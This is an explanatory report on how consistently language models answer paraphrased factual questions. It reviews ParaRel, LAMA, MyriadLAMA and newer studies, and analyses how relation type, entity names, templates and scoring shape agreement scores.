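# How the consistency of language models' factual answers varies with relation, entity popularity and entity name

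## What does it mean for a model to answer a factual question consistently?

Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to differently worded questions about one fact, whether or not the answer is right. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It also picks up many facts from that text, such as who wrote a book or where a company has its headquarters, but it does not always reproduce them reliably. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Scottish painter Anne Redpath. A model might complete one sentence to say that she passed away in Edinburgh, which is correct, and another to say that her life ended in London.

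A common summary of the research is that models are consistent about famous entities and one-to-one relations, such as country to capital, and that consistency drops sharply elsewhere. Testing that summary requires defining some terms and being careful about what the scores count.

### Facts, relations and names

Researchers usually take their facts from Wikidata, an open database and sister project of Wikipedia. A fact triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Anne Redpath, place of death, Edinburgh). The subject, and usually the object, is an entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation, product or work. The relation is the kind of link between the subject and object.

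Whether two different answers to a question contradict each other depends on the relation's cardinality, which is how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects an object can have. Place of death is many-to-one (N-1 in the literature), because many people die in Edinburgh but each person dies in one place. Many-to-one and one-to-one relations are single-valued, meaning that each subject has one correct object, so two different places of death for the same person contradict each other. Sharing a border is many-to-many (N-M), because Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, and each of those has other neighbours. The relation from a mother to her children is one-to-many, because she can have several children but each child has one mother. Both of these relations are many-valued, so two different answers may both be true, as when a model names Albania once and Bulgaria another time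 as a neighbour of Greece.

Most entities also have several names. An entity's canonical name is its title in a reference source, an alias is any other name for it, and a surface form is the exact string that appears in a text or question. Wikipedia records many aliases as redirects, so a reader who looks up "NYT" lands on the article "The New York Times". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these redirects to build RedirectQA, a set of questions in which the relation and the correct answer stay fixed while the subject's name changes.

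Entity popularity is how well known an entity is. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from page views, links, or the number of mentions in training text. Mentions are the closest measure of how often an entity appeared in a model's training data, but outsiders can rarely count them for commercial models. The many entities with few mentions are called long-tail entities.

### Asking a model for a fact

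In the experiments most relevant to this report, the model must answer using only its parameters, which are the numerical weights adjusted during training. It cannot use a search engine or consult documents. Researchers ask the question in one of two ways.

The older way to test whether a model knows a fact is to have it fill in a blank. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and defined a model as knowing the fact if it predicted the missing object. For their main set of Wikidata facts, they wrote one template per relation by hand, inserted each subject in turn, and checked how highly the model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. They found that other templates could do better or worse for a given relation and model, and argued that their test, LAMA, therefore measured a lower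 bound on what the model knew. With only one template per relation, LAMA could not show whether a model would give the same answer when the template changed.

Current chat models can take a question and reply in their own words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way on paraphrased questions, partly from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that overlapped too heavily with the original or failed two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions across four benchmarks and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92 to 98% of cases. The researchers switched off random sampling so that any change of answer had to come from the change of wording.

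### How ParaRel works

Much of the work on factual consistency goes back to ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built on LAMA in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 wordings for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 wordings per relation and an average of 8.63. They started with LAMA's template for each relation and added the correct paraphrases from an existing, automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known triple, extracted more templates from those sentences by hand, and added some wordings of their own. Two more experts reviewed and corrected the whole list, removing any wordings they could not agree on.

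As a check, graduate students judged 156 pairs of supposed paraphrases and 61 control pairs that mixed different relations. They agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. The students got a second look at any pair they had labeled differently, which may have raised the figures a little.

Most of the variation in wording is mild. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 involved a synonym, as in "died in" and "expired at", and 16 changed small function words. Others changed the tense or reordered the sentence. But a wording can keep the meaning and still be poor English. Hagström and colleagues found templates that fit poorly, such as "died at Edinburgh", in six relations, and the awkwardness affected the consistency of every model they tested.

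Elazar and colleagues limited each model to a list of candidate answers, made up of the correct objects for that relation in the database, so that a question about a birthplace could only produce a place such as Paris or Tokyo. Without this limit, a model completing "Showtime originally aired on ___" may well answer "tv", which is reasonable English but not a useful fact. The limit makes the task easier, so they took low scores as a sign that free answers would be even less consistent. In principle, they did not regard a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces, but the scoring compares strings, and Hagström and colleagues point out that the birthplace list includes both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that switches between the two is scored as inconsistent, although the difference is hardly an error.

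Elazar and colleagues classed 31 of the 38 relations as single-valued and computed the consistency score from these. They reported results for the other seven, which are many-valued, separately as determinism, because a change of answer there need not be a mistake. But Hagström and colleagues found triples in the single-valued part that shared a subject and relation but gave different objects. For example, one names Sony as the producer of the SNES-CD and another names Nintendo. They removed such cases and dropped the official-language relation, which left 30 relations and 21,830 triples in a revised version called ParaRel*.

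### Three scores and an example

ParaRel yields three main scores. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of wordings to which the model gives the same answer. A relation with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each fact, so 2 wordings make 1 pair and 20 make 190. Accuracy is the share of facts the model gets right under one wording, the original LAMA template, and consistent accuracy is the share it gets right under every wording.

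Suppose a model answers four wordings of the question about Redpath's death with Edinburgh, Edinburgh, Edinburgh and London. Three of the four answers are correct. Three of the six pairs of wordings include the London answer and therefore disagree, so pairwise agreement is 50%. The fact adds nothing to consistent accuracy. It counts towards accuracy only if the model answered LAMA's wording with Edinburgh.

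Real models' scores differ in the same way. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, reached 61.1% agreement, 48.1% accuracy and 29.5% consistent accuracy in the tests by Elazar and colleagues. Two years after those tests, the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, reached 71% agreement, 75% accuracy and 43% consistent accuracy on ParaRel*. The gap has not closed in newer systems. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, got 38.3% of SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over the paraphrases. These totals are close because gains and losses cancelled out, but the grade under the original wording differed from the majority grade for 13.9% of the questions.

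Researchers sometimes also report a more lenient score, the share of facts that a model gets right under at least one wording. For BERT-large it was 65.7%. Faghih and colleagues treat this score as an estimate of latent knowledge because, they argue, a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can give any answer. This argument is much weaker when the model chooses from a short list. A model that picks at random among five continents under each of eight wordings will pick the right one at least once about 83% of the time.

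### What agreement to expect by chance

A simple calculation helps in reading these numbers. Assume that for a given fact each wording draws its answer independently from the same distribution, in which the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, adding up to 1. The probability that two wordings both produce the first answer is p₁ × p₁, and likewise for each other answer. Two wordings cannot agree on two answers at once, so the probabilities add:

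expected agreement = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Every pair has this expectation, so the average over all pairs does too, however many wordings there are. Consistent accuracy, by contrast, tends to fall as the number of wordings grows. If each wording independently has a 90% chance of drawing the right answer, the chance that all of them do is 81% with 2 wordings and 12% with 20. Consistent accuracy is therefore a stricter test for relations with many wordings in ParaRel than for relations with few.

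For shares of 75% Edinburgh and 25% London, the formula gives 62.5% agreement, but the four answers above had only 50%. The figures differ because the calculation treats the observed shares as the underlying ones. Squaring the observed shares pairs each wording with all four, including itself. Ten of those 16 pairings agree, but 4 of the 10 pair a wording with itself. Excluding the self-pairings leaves 12, of which 6 agree. Faghih and colleagues report one minus the sum of squared observed shares as the probability that two paraphrases get different grades. With nine wordings, that understates disagreement between distinct wordings by one ninth.

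Independence is also an idealisation. It would hold if researchers drew wordings at random from everything a person might say, but a hand-made list contains near-duplicates, which may well tend to receive the same answer.

Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. If London were the correct answer, the expected agreement would be exactly the same. Answers that BERT-large gave under three ParaRel wordings, all published by Elazar and colleagues, show the possible combinations:

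| Subject and correct object | Answers | Correct answers | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, capital Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger, made by Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, made by Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Adriaan Pauw, born in Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
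| iCloud, made by Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The model was right once about the car and once about Pauw, a Dutch statesman. Its answers about the car agree more only because it gave the same wrong answer twice.

Accuracy tightly limits how consistent a model can be about a fact when it is nearly always right, but only loosely when it is nearly always wrong. If a is the share of answers that are correct, expected agreement lies between a² (when the errors scatter widely) and a² + (1 − a)² (when all the errors are the same wrong answer). The range is 81 to 82% for a model that is correct 90% of the time, and about 1% to 82% for one that is correct 10% of the time.

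Consistency has to be calculated for each fact separately and then averaged. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) make this point in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, using reasoning problems with two possible answers. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy overall. If it gets either every version of a problem right or every version wrong, its answers to two versions of the same problem always match. If its errors instead depend on the wording, and it gets 80% of the versions of each problem right, the two answers match in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases.

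A question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, but factual questions have many, and the three grades that Faghih and colleagues use do not distinguish between them. Microsoft, Google and Sony would all be graded incorrect, and so would count as full agreement. Consistency scores based on grades therefore tend to be higher than scores based on the answers themselves.

### Consistency without knowledge

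Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. Because its answer for a relation never changes, it scores 100% on pairwise agreement, and its consistent accuracy is the same as its accuracy, 23.1%. Three of the seven language models in the study had lower consistent accuracy than this baseline.

Refusal has a similar effect in current tests. In one of the runs by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, declined to answer about 95% of a sample of SimpleQA questions. It answered 0.9% of the benchmark correctly, and its answers received more than one grade in only 4.2% of the sets of paraphrases. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly, but its answers received more than one grade in 29.7% of the sets.

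Random guesses also agree some of the time, and more often when the candidate list is short. Two random guesses match 20% of the time among five continents and 0.5% of the time among 200 cities. Statisticians who measure agreement between human raters often subtract the agreement expected by chance. ParaRel's score has no such correction, so two relations can score differently partly because their candidate lists differ in length.

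## How much does consistency differ from one relation to another?

BERT-large averaged 61.1% agreement, but its consistency varied widely between relations. Elazar and colleagues report 92% for capital-of and 44% for owned-by. The standard deviation across the 31 single-valued relations, which is roughly the typical distance of a relation's score from the average, was 23 points. Some relations almost certainly scored below 44% or above 92%, because otherwise nearly every relation would have to score exactly 44% or exactly 92% to produce a standard deviation that large.

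The choice of facts explains very little of the difference between relations. The single-valued relations in ParaRel have about 750 facts each on average, and with that many facts the standard error of a relation's score is at most 2 points. For record labels, the smallest relation, with 53 facts, it is at most 7 points.

The standard deviation across relations was between 18 and 24 points for all seven models in the study, but a relation with high agreement in one model did not always have high agreement in another. Agreement on original-language, which links a film or other work to the language it was made in, ranged from 52% to 90% across models, while the models' overall averages ranged only from 50% to 61%.

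These figures only partly support the idea that models are consistent on one-to-one relations and inconsistent on others. Capital-of fits this idea well. But original-language is many-to-one, because many works share a language, and the best model scores 90% on it, almost as high as BERT-large's score on capital-of.

### The re-test with LLaMA

Hagström and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on ParaRel*, their cleaned version of ParaRel with 30 relations. Removing the ambiguous duplicates made almost no difference to BERT-large. Its consistency averaged 60% with the same standard deviation of 23 points, so the duplicates were not the main source of the spread between relations.

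They also tested LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. To get an answer, they inserted each candidate into the sentence and chose the one that produced the most probable sentence according to the model. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 67% agreement, with a standard deviation of 18 points between relations. The largest, with 65 billion, reached 71%, and its standard deviation was only slightly lower, at 16 points.

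The standard deviation of consistent accuracy was 27 points for BERT-large and 28 for every size of LLaMA, so the spread did not narrow. Some of that spread arises because the number of wordings in ParaRel varies from one relation to another.

### Four effects of the test format

Hagström and colleagues looked for features of the test that could change the score without any change in what a model knows. They found four and compared the agreement of affected and unaffected cases:

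| Feature of the test | Relations compared | BERT-large | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers overlap in meaning: yes / no | 12 / 18 | 51% / 67% | 63% / 69% | 67% / 74% |
| Ill-fitting template: both wordings / one / neither | 6 | 32% / 48% / 72% | 35% / 56% / 76% | 39% / 62% / 77% |
| Correct object reads unnaturally: yes / no | 3 | 45% / 59% | 45% / 66% | 43% / 68% |
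| Subject's name resembles the answer: yes / no | 9 | 81% / 55% | 87% / 72% | 86% / 76% |

Candidate answers overlap in 12 relations, most of which mix cities and countries, as the birthplace list does with Glasgow and Scotland. The list for field of work includes both biology and science. The list for religion has Catholicism, Christian and Christianity as separate answers, so a model that changes "Christianity" to "Christian" to suit the grammar is counted as inconsistent. The list for profession also overlaps, and since a person can be both a diplomat and a politician, two different answers may both be true.

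Because this comparison is between whole relations, we can use it to estimate how much of the spread the overlap could explain. One group has 40% of the relations and the other has 60%, so the variance between the groups is 0.4 × 0.6 times the squared gap between their averages. For BERT-large, the gap is 16 points, which gives a variance of 61. The total variance is 23², or 529, so the overlap could explain about 12% of it. For LLaMA 65B, the share is about 5%.

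Even these shares may be too high, because the affected relations differ from the others in more than their candidate lists. The larger version of Atlas, a model that reads 20 retrieved Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 78% on the relations with overlapping candidates and 77% on the rest. If overlap always lowered the score, Atlas should have scored lower on the relations with overlapping candidates.

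**Awkward templates.** Hagström and colleagues list 21 awkward templates, including "died at" followed by a city, "is France citizen", and several templates for professions that lack "a" or "an". They suggest that models learn to produce fluent text before they learn facts, and so may choose the candidate that makes the more fluent sentence over the true one.

This is the best controlled of the four comparisons because it mostly compares different wordings of the same facts. (One relation has only one awkward template, so it contributes no pairs in which both wordings are awkward.) For LLaMA 65B, agreement falls from 77% when neither wording is awkward to 62% when one is and 39% when both are. Two awkward templates agree less often than an awkward and a fluent one, so each awkward template seems to distort the answer in its own way rather than push the model towards a shared wrong answer.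 The total drop for LLaMA 65B is 38 points, almost as large as the 40-point drop for the smaller BERT-large.

Some correct answers read unnaturally even when the template is fine, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun", which needs "the" before "Sun". This mainly affects objects in the field-of-work, named-after and part-of relations. The gap between facts with natural objects and facts with unnatural ones is 25 points for LLaMA 65B and 14 for BERT-large. But the two groups contain different facts, and those with unnatural objects may also be harder or less clearly defined.

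The name "Nokia N9" is enough to guess that Nokia made the phone. In nine relations, more than a fifth of the subjects have names that overlap with the correct object in this way. The overlap raises agreement by 26 points for BERT-large but only 10 for LLaMA 65B, perhaps because the larger model knows more of the facts that names don't reveal. BERT-large scored only 44% on owned-by, even though it is one of these nine relations.

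### Relations with a common default answer

Consistency could also depend on how concentrated a relation's answers are. For instance, if most of the works in the original-language relation were in English, a model with no information about a particular film could answer "English" every time and be perfectly consistent.

ParaRel's relations differ a lot in how often the most common object is the correct answer. A baseline that always gives that object is right 23.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 21 points across relations. Suppose a model guesses by drawing from a relation's overall distribution of answers. Two independent guesses will agree at least 36% of the time if one answer accounts for 60% of the facts, but only about 3% of the time if there are 30 equally common answers.

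Models seem to have default answers. When BERT-large got a fact wrong under every wording, its answers still agreed for 48% of pairs of wordings, compared with 50% for LLaMA 65B. Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Hagström and colleagues measured how much of this agreement comes from concentration, or how much concentration adds to the differences between relations.

Default answers can also lower agreement, because the default may change with the wording. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, replaced the subject with meaningless text such as "N/A" and checked which answers a model still favoured. For the relation instance-of, "science" received an average probability of 8% across templates, but 53% under the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". A model that does not know the fact could answer "science" under that template and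 something else under another.

### What more varied wordings changed

Zhao and colleagues built the MyriadLAMA dataset mainly to replace ParaRel's mild paraphrases with more varied ones. For each of 41 relations, they wrote five quite different templates by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, which gave 100 templates per relation after human review. They also used several names for many subjects, 2.47 on average.

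BERT-large's agreement fell from 61% on ParaRel to 17% on MyriadLAMA. Most of this drop can't be attributed to the variety of templates alone, because MyriadLAMA also has no list of candidate answers and includes many-valued relations. Some of its templates also change the meaning a little. For example, one template for place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", but a person may have lived in one town and died in another. The first author rated 200 templates from each collection without seeing their source, and found that 83% of MyriadLAMA's were true for every pair that satisfied the relation, compared with 90.5% of ParaRel's.

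A comparison within MyriadLAMA avoids most of these problems. BERT-large's answers agreed for 29% of pairs of templates that came from the same handwritten sentence, but for only 11% of pairs that came from different ones. More varied wording therefore lowers agreement considerably. Wording also mattered more than the subject's name in this test, since agreement was 15% when only the template changed and 55% when only the name did.

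Zhao and colleagues pooled their agreement scores over all relations, so the spread between relations can't be compared with ParaRel's. But they measured how much a relation's accuracy depends on the template. BERT-large got 0.1% of facts right with the worst template for each relation and 37% with the best. With a different set of templates, the ranking of relations could easily have been different.

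The format of the answer matters a lot in newer models. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model without further training to follow instructions, gave one-word answers only 16% of the time when it was given just an instruction to fill in the blank with one word, and its agreement was 2%. After four solved examples in the same template, it gave one-word answers 92% of the time and agreement rose to 40%.

The larger Llama 3 70B, tested on the five handwritten templates per relation with the same kind of examples, was right 82% of the time, but its agreement was 46%. If each fact had only one correct answer and different phrasings of that answer always matched, 82% accuracy would mean that at least about 64% of pairs agreed. The missing agreement must come from pairs of answers that were both marked correct but did not match each other. This can happen because MyriadLAMA accepts several correct objects for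 some questions and several names for an object, such as "UK" and "Britain", or because an answer contains stray extra words. A good part of this model's apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the scoring.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

A search found no agreement scores by relation for models from 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether the spread between relations has narrowed since LLaMA.

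*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) is the closest newer work. It tested models including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 on BEAR, a dataset of 60 single-valued relations with five wordings each, which was designed to avoid relations with very unbalanced answers. The paper used agreement between wordings as a measure of confidence. If four of the five wordings produced the model's final answer, its confidence was 80%. The paper then compared confidence with correctness using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

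Averaged over all relations, BERT-large scored 0.31, Qwen3.5 9B 0.15 and Gemma 3 12B 0.12. The lower scores mean that agreement is a much better sign of correctness in the two newer models than in BERT, although part of the improvement may reflect their higher accuracy.

A comparison between types of relation on BEAR would also need to account for chance agreement. Its 14 one-to-one relations offer 60 candidate answers per question, and its 46 many-to-one relations offer 6.5 on average. Random guesses would agree about 2% of the time in a one-to-one relation and about 15% in a many-to-one relation with the average number of candidates.

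Other recent studies compare whole benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of around 70 to 85% of questions, with lower consistency on two of the benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues report separate results for SimpleQA and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, each of these two benchmarks mixes many kinds of fact.

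### How much of the spread is knowledge?

Elazar and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base, a Facebook model based on BERT, to 0.82 for BERT-large. They probably calculated these across relations, in which case accuracy statistically accounts for between 45% and 67% of the differences in agreement. These percentages probably overstate the role of knowledge, because an awkward template or a name that contains the answer affects both accuracy and agreement.

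Their results for models trained on different amounts of text also suggest that knowledge matters. The table adds BERT-large and the largest LLaMA, which Hagström and colleagues tested on ParaRel*, and gives each average with its standard deviation between relations:

| Model | Training text | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reduced size | 1 million tokens | 11 ± 9% | 37 ± 11% |
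| RoBERTa-base | 10 million tokens | 17 ± 16% | 30 ± 13% |
| RoBERTa-base | 100 million tokens | 22 ± 17% | 32 ± 13% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 billion tokens | 38 ± 23% | 51 ± 20% |
| BERT-large | 3.3 billion words | 48 ± 26% | 61 ± 23% |
| LLaMA 65B | over 1 trillion tokens | 75 ± 19% | 71 ± 16% |

The spreads in agreement and accuracy both grow and then shrink. One plausible explanation is that a model with very little training is inconsistent on almost every relation, then learns some relations well before others, and later partly catches up on the rest. However, the models also differ in size and design. The standard RoBERTa-base, which was trained on more text than BERT, does not fit the pattern neatly, with agreement of 52 ± 18%.

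Missing knowledge can't fully explain the differences between relations. When Elazar and colleagues kept only the facts that BERT-large got right under at least one wording, average agreement rose to 65%, but the standard deviation between relations was still 24 points. But some of those facts may have been lucky guesses.

The experiments with Atlas come closest to separating the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of the test. Without its retrieved passages, the smaller version of Atlas reached 60% agreement, with a standard deviation of 23 points across relations, about the same as BERT-large. With them, it reached 74%, with a standard deviation of 15. When Hagström and colleagues gave it passages retrieved for a different subject, it reached 61%, with a standard deviation of 22. So the relevant information in the passages, rather than their mere presence, reduced the differences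 between relations.

The fall in standard deviation from 23 to 15 points is a 57% drop in the variance between relations, so missing knowledge seems to cause somewhat more than half of the variance in small models of that generation. The remaining 15 points did not shrink when Atlas received the same relevant passages for every wording of a question. The templates and scoring therefore probably explain much of what remains, although Atlas still got about a fifth of the facts wrong. LLaMA 65B had a standard deviation of 16 points without any passages, which suggests that the templates and scoring account for a larger share of the variance in models that know more.

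## Are models inconsistent on many-valued relations, or is the test at fault?

Greece has four land neighbours: Albania, North Macedonia, Bulgaria and Turkey. If a model names Albania under one wording of a question about Greece's neighbours and Bulgaria under another, both answers are right, but pairwise agreement is zero. A model that knew all four and picked one with equal probability each time would always be right, but it would give the same answer to two wordings only 4 × (1/4)², or 25%, of the time.

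This model's accuracy depends on the answer key. If the key accepts only Albania, the model scores 25% under any one wording, and the chance that its answers to four wordings all match the key is 0.4%. If the key accepts all four neighbours, both figures are 100%. Agreement is 25% with either key.

The same thing happens with real answers. Under three ParaRel wordings, BERT-large named Greece, Turkey and Kosovo as neighbours of Albania. Elazar and colleagues point out that Greece and Kosovo are correct, but the object in the test triple is Serbia. The three answers all differ from it and from each other. Serbia borders Albania only if Kosovo counts as part of Serbia.

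### Accuracy by type of relation

LAMA's results from 2019 gave some early support to the idea that models do best on one-to-one relations. Petroni and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three types of relation. The table shows four of their six models, along with a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object:

| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Baseline | BERT-large | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | fairseq-fconv |
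|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% | 36.5% | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% | 18.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 7.4% | 12.0% |

The one-to-one class contains only two relations. Petroni and colleagues give capital-of as their example, while *BEAR* (2024), which introduced the dataset of that name, gives has-capital. The class therefore seems to contain only the link between places and their capitals, read in both directions. BERT-large clearly got many capitals right, but its 74.5% score doesn't show that one-to-one relations are easy in general.

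The other two classes, many-to-one and many-to-many relations, contain 97% of the facts, and the pattern there is less clear. BERT-large did 10 points better on many-to-one relations, but three of the six models, fairseq-fconv and both versions of ELMo, did better on many-to-many ones.

These scores already include a correction for multiple answers. When the test fact was that Greece borders Bulgaria, Petroni and colleagues removed Greece's other known neighbours from the candidates before ranking them. A model that ranked Albania first and Bulgaria second would still be scored as correct. But the correction only works for answers that the data contain. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) count more than one answer for only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 subject-relation pairs, so the correction could have removed few answers unless Petroni and colleagues used a fuller list.

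Kalo and Fichtel also say that LAMA marks "Indonesian" wrong when the expected answer for Barack Obama's languages is "English", even though Wikidata lists both. That would happen if someone ran the test without the correction or with data that left out Indonesian.

### Agreement on many-valued relations

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large's agreement was 52.9% on ParaRel's seven many-valued relations and 61.1% on the single-valued ones. For RoBERTa-base, the figures were 44.6% and 52.1%.

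Elazar and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not comparable, because they cover different relations. A rough calculation supports this. BERT-large's scores on the single-valued relations had a standard deviation of 23 points. If the many-valued relations vary as much, an average over seven of them has a standard error of 23/√7, or about 9 points. The gap for BERT-large is 8 points, so it could easily come from the choice of relations. RoBERTa-base's similar gap adds little evidence of a real difference, since it comes from the same seven relations.

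The scores do rule out the idea that BERT-large usually spread its answers evenly over a long list of correct ones. For any fact, pairwise agreement can't be higher than the share of wordings that received the most common answer. BERT-large's average agreement was 52.9%, so on average at least 52.9% of a fact's wordings received the same answer. The figure doesn't show whether that answer was correct.

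Elazar and colleagues describe a fully deterministic model as one that returns all the answers in the same order every time, but their score compares only the first answers. A model that always named Albania first and then listed random countries would therefore count as fully deterministic.

### Relations in the wrong class

Comparing the two types of relation also requires classifying them correctly, but LAMA and ParaRel classify some relations differently. LAMA treats 25 of its 41 relations as single-valued, while ParaRel uses 38 of the same 41 and treats 31 as single-valued. At least six relations must therefore be many-to-many in LAMA and single-valued in ParaRel.

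Including the official-language relation in the test was one clear mistake. Hagström and colleagues found that 280 of the relation's 900 entries shared a subject with another entry, because many countries have several official languages. In the other relations, such duplicates never exceeded 10% of entries. Even so, a model that named Sony once and Nintendo once as the producer of the SNES-CD would score lower on agreement, though both answers are in the data.

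Counting duplicates finds only the cases where the data contain both answers. Across the 31 relations, 647 of 23,097 entries (2.8%) were duplicates. None of the 821 entries for profession was a duplicate, although one person can have several professions. Another dataset, built for a 2022 competition on extracting complete lists of answers, lists an average of 7.4 professions per person. It also lists an average of 1.7 languages per person, whereas ParaRel's relation for the languages a person communicates in had only 2 duplicates among 924 entries.

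So ParaRel's single-valued part probably contains many more facts with several right answers than the duplicates suggest. Removing the duplicates hardly changed BERT-large's agreement, but this doesn't show that misclassified relations are harmless, because profession and communicated-in stayed in the test. (Some other relations have several answers mainly because the right answer changes over time.)

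### Fairer measures

Suppose someone asks a model for three neighbours of Greece. Under one wording it lists Albania, Bulgaria and Turkey, and under another it lists Bulgaria, Turkey and North Macedonia. Ordinary pairwise agreement compares Albania with Bulgaria and comes to zero. Three other measures give a better picture:

- **Validity** is the share of answers that are correct. All six are, so it is 100%.
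- **Overlap** is the number of countries on both lists divided by the number on either. Two of the four countries are on both lists, so it is 50%.
- **Stability of order** is the share of pairs of shared answers that come in the same order. Bulgaria comes before Turkey on both lists, so it is 100%.

Overlap, like pairwise agreement, needs to be compared with chance. Any two lists of three countries drawn from the same four must share at least two, so the lowest possible score here is 50%. Lists drawn at random would average 62.5%. A high overlap is stronger evidence of consistency when the model could have chosen from many more answers.

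Overlap and order also don't show whether the answers are true. To compare a list with an answer key, researchers usually calculate its precision, the share of listed answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that are listed. In Kalo and Fichtel's example, the key for the actress Natalie Portman's languages is English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers English, Spanish, French and Italian gets three of its four answers right, a precision of 75%, and lists three of the five correct languages, a recall of 60%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 67%.

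The accuracy of these scores depends on the answer key. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a comparison of Wikidata's lists of children with the number of children stated in text. Of 86,200 people with a stated number, only 2.65% had a complete list. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) introduces a dataset that includes every valid object in Wikidata for LAMA's 41 relations. This solves the problem of accepting only one answer, but the dataset still omits correct answers that are missing from Wikidata.

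The competition's data have similar problems. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) includes some of the answers that were marked wrong for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The answer key listed Lady Gaga only as a singer and songwriter, so "actress" was marked wrong. It listed two neighbours for Bahrain, Iran and Saudi Arabia, both across water, but none for Barbados, so "Trinidad and Tobago", also across water, was marked wrong.

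### What happens when models give complete lists

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, tested BERT-large on seven many-valued relations from LAMA, with about 200 subjects for each. They wrote 50 prompts per relation, took the 500 words the model ranked highest under each prompt, and filtered out words of the wrong type.

When each relation used its best prompt and any valid object counted as correct, the model's first answer was right for 93% of countries' official languages and 85% of countries' neighbours, but only 59% of people's occupations and 38% of the neighbours of states and provinces. A relation can have several right answers and still be easy. Singhania and colleagues attribute the low scores on states to obscure subjects. For occupations, they found that the model mostly produced common professions.

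The complete lists were much worse. Even when the researchers cut each list at the length that gave the best score, the average F1 was 61%. When they had to choose the length without seeing the answers, F1 fell to 49.5%. About 28% of the valid objects were missing from the candidates, and another 27% ranked below the best cut-off.

For all seven relations, the prompt that gave the best first answers was not the one that gave the best lists. For neighbours of countries and for occupations, the two prompts differed only in whether they ended with a full stop. Wording therefore affects more than the order of the valid answers, because otherwise every prompt for a relation would have had the same list score.

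GPT-3 did better. Alivanistos and colleagues gave it four solved examples for each of the competition's 12 relations. They compared ordinary questions, such as "Which countries neighbour Fiji?", with prompts that gave only a subject and relation for the model to complete. The average F1 was 63% with questions and 66% with the other format.

F1 varied most with the style for parent companies, by 20 points, although most companies in the data have no parent. It varied less for the relations with the longest lists, by 2.5 points for professions and 5 points for neighbouring states. However, the test had only 50 subjects per relation, and a stable average can hide many changes in individual lists.

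They also asked GPT-3 to check its own answers. After the model listed Libya as a neighbour of Niger, for example, they asked it whether "Niger neighbours Libya" was true or false. Of the answers that the model gave and then rejected, 61% were missing from the key and 39% were in it. This kind of test would be a good measure of consistency for many-valued relations, because a model fails it only by contradicting itself, not by naming different correct answers.

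Singhania and colleagues tried the same kind of check with BERT-large, but the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for nearly every candidate, so its answers were hardly useful for telling right candidates from wrong ones.

Kalo and Fichtel tested open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 234 relations. The best model had an F1 of 18%, compared with 53% on LAMA. Multiple answers can't be the main reason for the lower score, because only 9% of the questions have more than one. The new questions also cover many obscure entities and accept answers of any length, whereas every answer in LAMA is a single common word.

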